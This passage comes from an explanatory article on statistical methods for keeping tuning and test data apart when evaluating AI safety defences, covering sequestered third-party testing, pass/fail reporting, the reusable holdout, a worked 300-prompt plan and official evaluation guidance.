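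For events with no fixed number of trials, such as incidents per month, an evaluator can toss a coin to assign each event to the tuning data or the test data. The two counts are independent if the total follows a Poisson distribution. If incidents come in bursts, the total varies more than a Poisson total would, and the two counts are positively correlated.

### Tests held by a third party

All these designs rely on the developer's discipline, but an outside tester can partly reduce that reliance. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for outside testing, which it describes as a sequestered testbed that reduces the risk of contamination. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, data owners can submit original data sets to learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to see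 how they compare with others. The first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test whether AI systems are safe.

Safety benchmarks have adopted similar rules. *K-Bench*, a test of how language models handle high-risk mental health conversations, has a public leaderboard but withholds some of its material. *K-Bench* (2026) explains that releasing this material would let developers optimise directly against the test, so nobody could tell real progress from familiarity with the test. Scale AI and a centre at NIST developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell says that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that holding the data out was key.

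Test prompts are harder to keep secret when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because each test sends the developer the prompts. The tester has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. Outside testing also costs money and takes time, and a developer that receives a score after every submission can still use the scores to tune the model.

The tester can limit this by revealing less about the results. Suppose he replies only "pass" or "fail", and testing ends at the first pass. When the developer submits her third version, all she knows about the test prompts is that her first two versions failed. She could have decided before testing began what to submit after each failure. Her versions are therefore statistically equivalent to a fixed list, even though she wrote each one after hearing the previous result, so the Bonferroni correction works.

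With 150 prompts, a pass mark of no failures and a single attempt, a version with a failure rate above 2.0% has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the tester allows five attempts, the same guarantee holds only for failure rates above 3.0%. If the tester reported the number of failures instead of only pass or fail, the developer's second version could depend on any of 151 possible results, and the number of versions she might submit would grow with every report.

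A result of "fail" alone doesn't help her find the fault, so she needs good tuning data of her own. The pass mark is also so strict that a version with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within either limit, would be more likely than not to fail each attempt.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, also called the reusable holdout, for analysts who want numerical answers to many questions. The developer never sees the holdout. She asks an algorithm for, say, the failure rate of a new version, and it proceeds as follows:

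1. It computes the rate on the tuning set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold T, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the rate on the tuning set. The developer learns almost nothing about the holdout, except that she has not overfitted much.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout rate plus fresh noise, and deducts one from a budget B.
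5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The noise added to the returned rate has scale σ. The threshold gets two noise terms, one of scale 2σ that stays the same until the next large gap and one of scale 4σ that is drawn again for each question. Questions that reveal no overfitting don't use up the budget, so with enough data she can ask a great many of them.

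A few hundred prompts are not enough. With 150 prompts in each set and a true failure rate of 10%, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of 3.5 points from chance alone. A threshold much below 7 points would use up the budget on chance differences, but a threshold of 7 would let her overfit by several points without warning.

The noise is an even bigger obstacle. Changing one of n prompts moves the holdout rate by at most 1/n, so with noise of scale b, it changes the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of e^(1/(nb)). The theory then guarantees that for any version she chooses using that answer, the holdout failure rate is, on average, within the same factor of the true rate. If she wants a version with a true rate of 10% to have an average holdout rate no lower than about 9%, 1/(nb) can be at most 0.1, so b must be at least 10/n. With 150 prompts,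 the noise would have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, nearly as large as the rate itself. With 15,000 prompts, it would be 0.09 points. These figures cover a single answer, and each further answer weakens the guarantee.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so less noise may work in practice. But for a small safety set, reporting only pass or fail and fixing the number of attempts gives a firmer guarantee and is much simpler to run.

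### A plan for 300 prompts

Suppose the developer has 50 harmful prompts from each of six sources. She wants to choose among 20 settings of a defence like SafeMERGE, one for each combination of five thresholds and four reference models. The table compares her options.

| Design | Prompts behind the final score | 95% upper bound if none fails | Where the bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting fixed in advance | 300 | 1.0% | The six sources |
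| Random split, 75% for tuning | 75 | 3.9% | The six sources |
| Random split, half for tuning | 150 | 2.0% | The six sources |
| All settings on all prompts, corrected | 300 | 2.0% | The six sources |
| Nested cross-validation by source | 300 | No exact bound | – |
| Three sources for tuning, three for the test | 150 | 2.0% | Three sources that played no part in tuning |

The last design gives the same 2.0% as the correction, but for sources the developer didn't tune on. It also lets her read every failure in the tuning set and add new settings whenever she likes. Its main cost is that only three sources guide the choice. She could carry it out like this:

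1. She writes down the 20 settings, the rule for choosing among them and the result she would need for release. The rule includes a limit on refusals of harmless prompts. She divides a set of harmless prompts between tuning and test as well.
2. She has a colleague search for near-copies across the six sources. If two sources borrowed from each other, they go into the same half.
3. The colleague draws lots to assign three sources to tuning and three to the test, and keeps the test prompts.
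4. She uses five of the 150 tuning prompts for debugging and runs all 20 settings on the other 145. She also checks the grader's labels against human labels on these responses, and then stops changing the grader.
5. She picks one setting. The colleague runs it once on the 150 test prompts.

The tuning set is large enough to find a setting that is clearly better than the rest. If one setting had a true failure rate of 4% and the other 19 had 10%, she would pick the right one about three times in four if the errors were independent, and more often if they were positively correlated. The tuning set is too small to separate settings whose failure rates differ by only a percentage point or two, but choosing the wrong one of those would raise the failure rate only slightly.

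If the chosen setting fails on three prompts from one test source and none from the other two, she should report 3 failures in 150, a rate of 2.0% with a 95% upper bound of 5.1%, and give the count for each source. The source with the failures has a rate of 6% and an upper bound of 14.8%, which readers should know if they expect attacks of that kind. She may also report her score on the tuning prompts, but only if she states that it helped to choose the setting.

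The 5.1% bound applies to an equal mix of prompts like those from the three test sources. A bound for other sources must also allow for differences between sources. NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, uses generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate this variation, but three sources are too few to estimate it well. A standard calculation that treats the three rates as the data gives an upper bound of 7.8%, but it assumes the rates are normally distributed, and two of hers are zero. She would do better to report the three counts and say that she has no reliable bound for new sources.

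Once she changes the defence in response to the three failures, the 150 test prompts become tuning data. They are still useful for tuning, but the next version will need new test prompts from sources she hasn't used.

### What to report

A reader can't reconstruct any of this from a score. The report has to include the history of the test, which for this plan would fit into a small table:

| Item | Example |
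|---|---|
| Choices tuned | Merging threshold, reference model, grader instructions |
| Tuning data | 150 harmful prompts from sources A, C and F |
| Settings tried | 20, all listed before the first run |
| Test data | 150 harmful prompts from sources B, D and E |
| Runs on the test data | One |
| Access to test prompts and scores | One colleague before the final run, the developer afterwards |
| Retirement | The day the developer read the three failures |

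The number of settings should include the discarded ones, and the entry on access should cover scores as well as prompts.

Angulo and colleagues found in an audit that evaluators rarely report such precautions in full, and they offer a form that would complement this table. For each of their five types of contamination, the evaluator marks the risk as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. For every "unknown", she explains whether nobody outside the company could check, she could have checked but didn't, or she knows but must keep the answer confidential. This makes it easier for her to be candid about a model whose training data she can't see. She also reports the number of attempts at the items and how she resolved them, but she would still need to add the number of settings compared on the test set, which is a separate count. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody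 can verify the entries from outside.

### Official guidance

The Network's document, published in July 2026, gives the most specific guidance on keeping tuning and test data separate. The Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts or settings on different data from the set used for the final results, and calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. If a benchmark has no ready-made split, evaluators should make one and explain how they allocated the items. They should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. The document does not cover safeguard tests, red-teaming or measurements of how a model tends to behave, but its reasons for separating the data apply equally to those tests.

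The document builds on AI 800-2, a NIST draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report results. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists avoiding data leakage among the standards its researchers follow, and has them report negative results as well as positive ones.

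According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary, but is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter, according to the Network, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A score lacks internal validity if the developer tuned on the test items, so the requirement should rule out such scores.

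The code also addresses the risk that a developer keeps data from outside tests run on its own servers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' permission. They also agree to give those evaluators relevant training data, test sets and past results. Evaluators who receive both the training data and the test sets can search the training data for test items.
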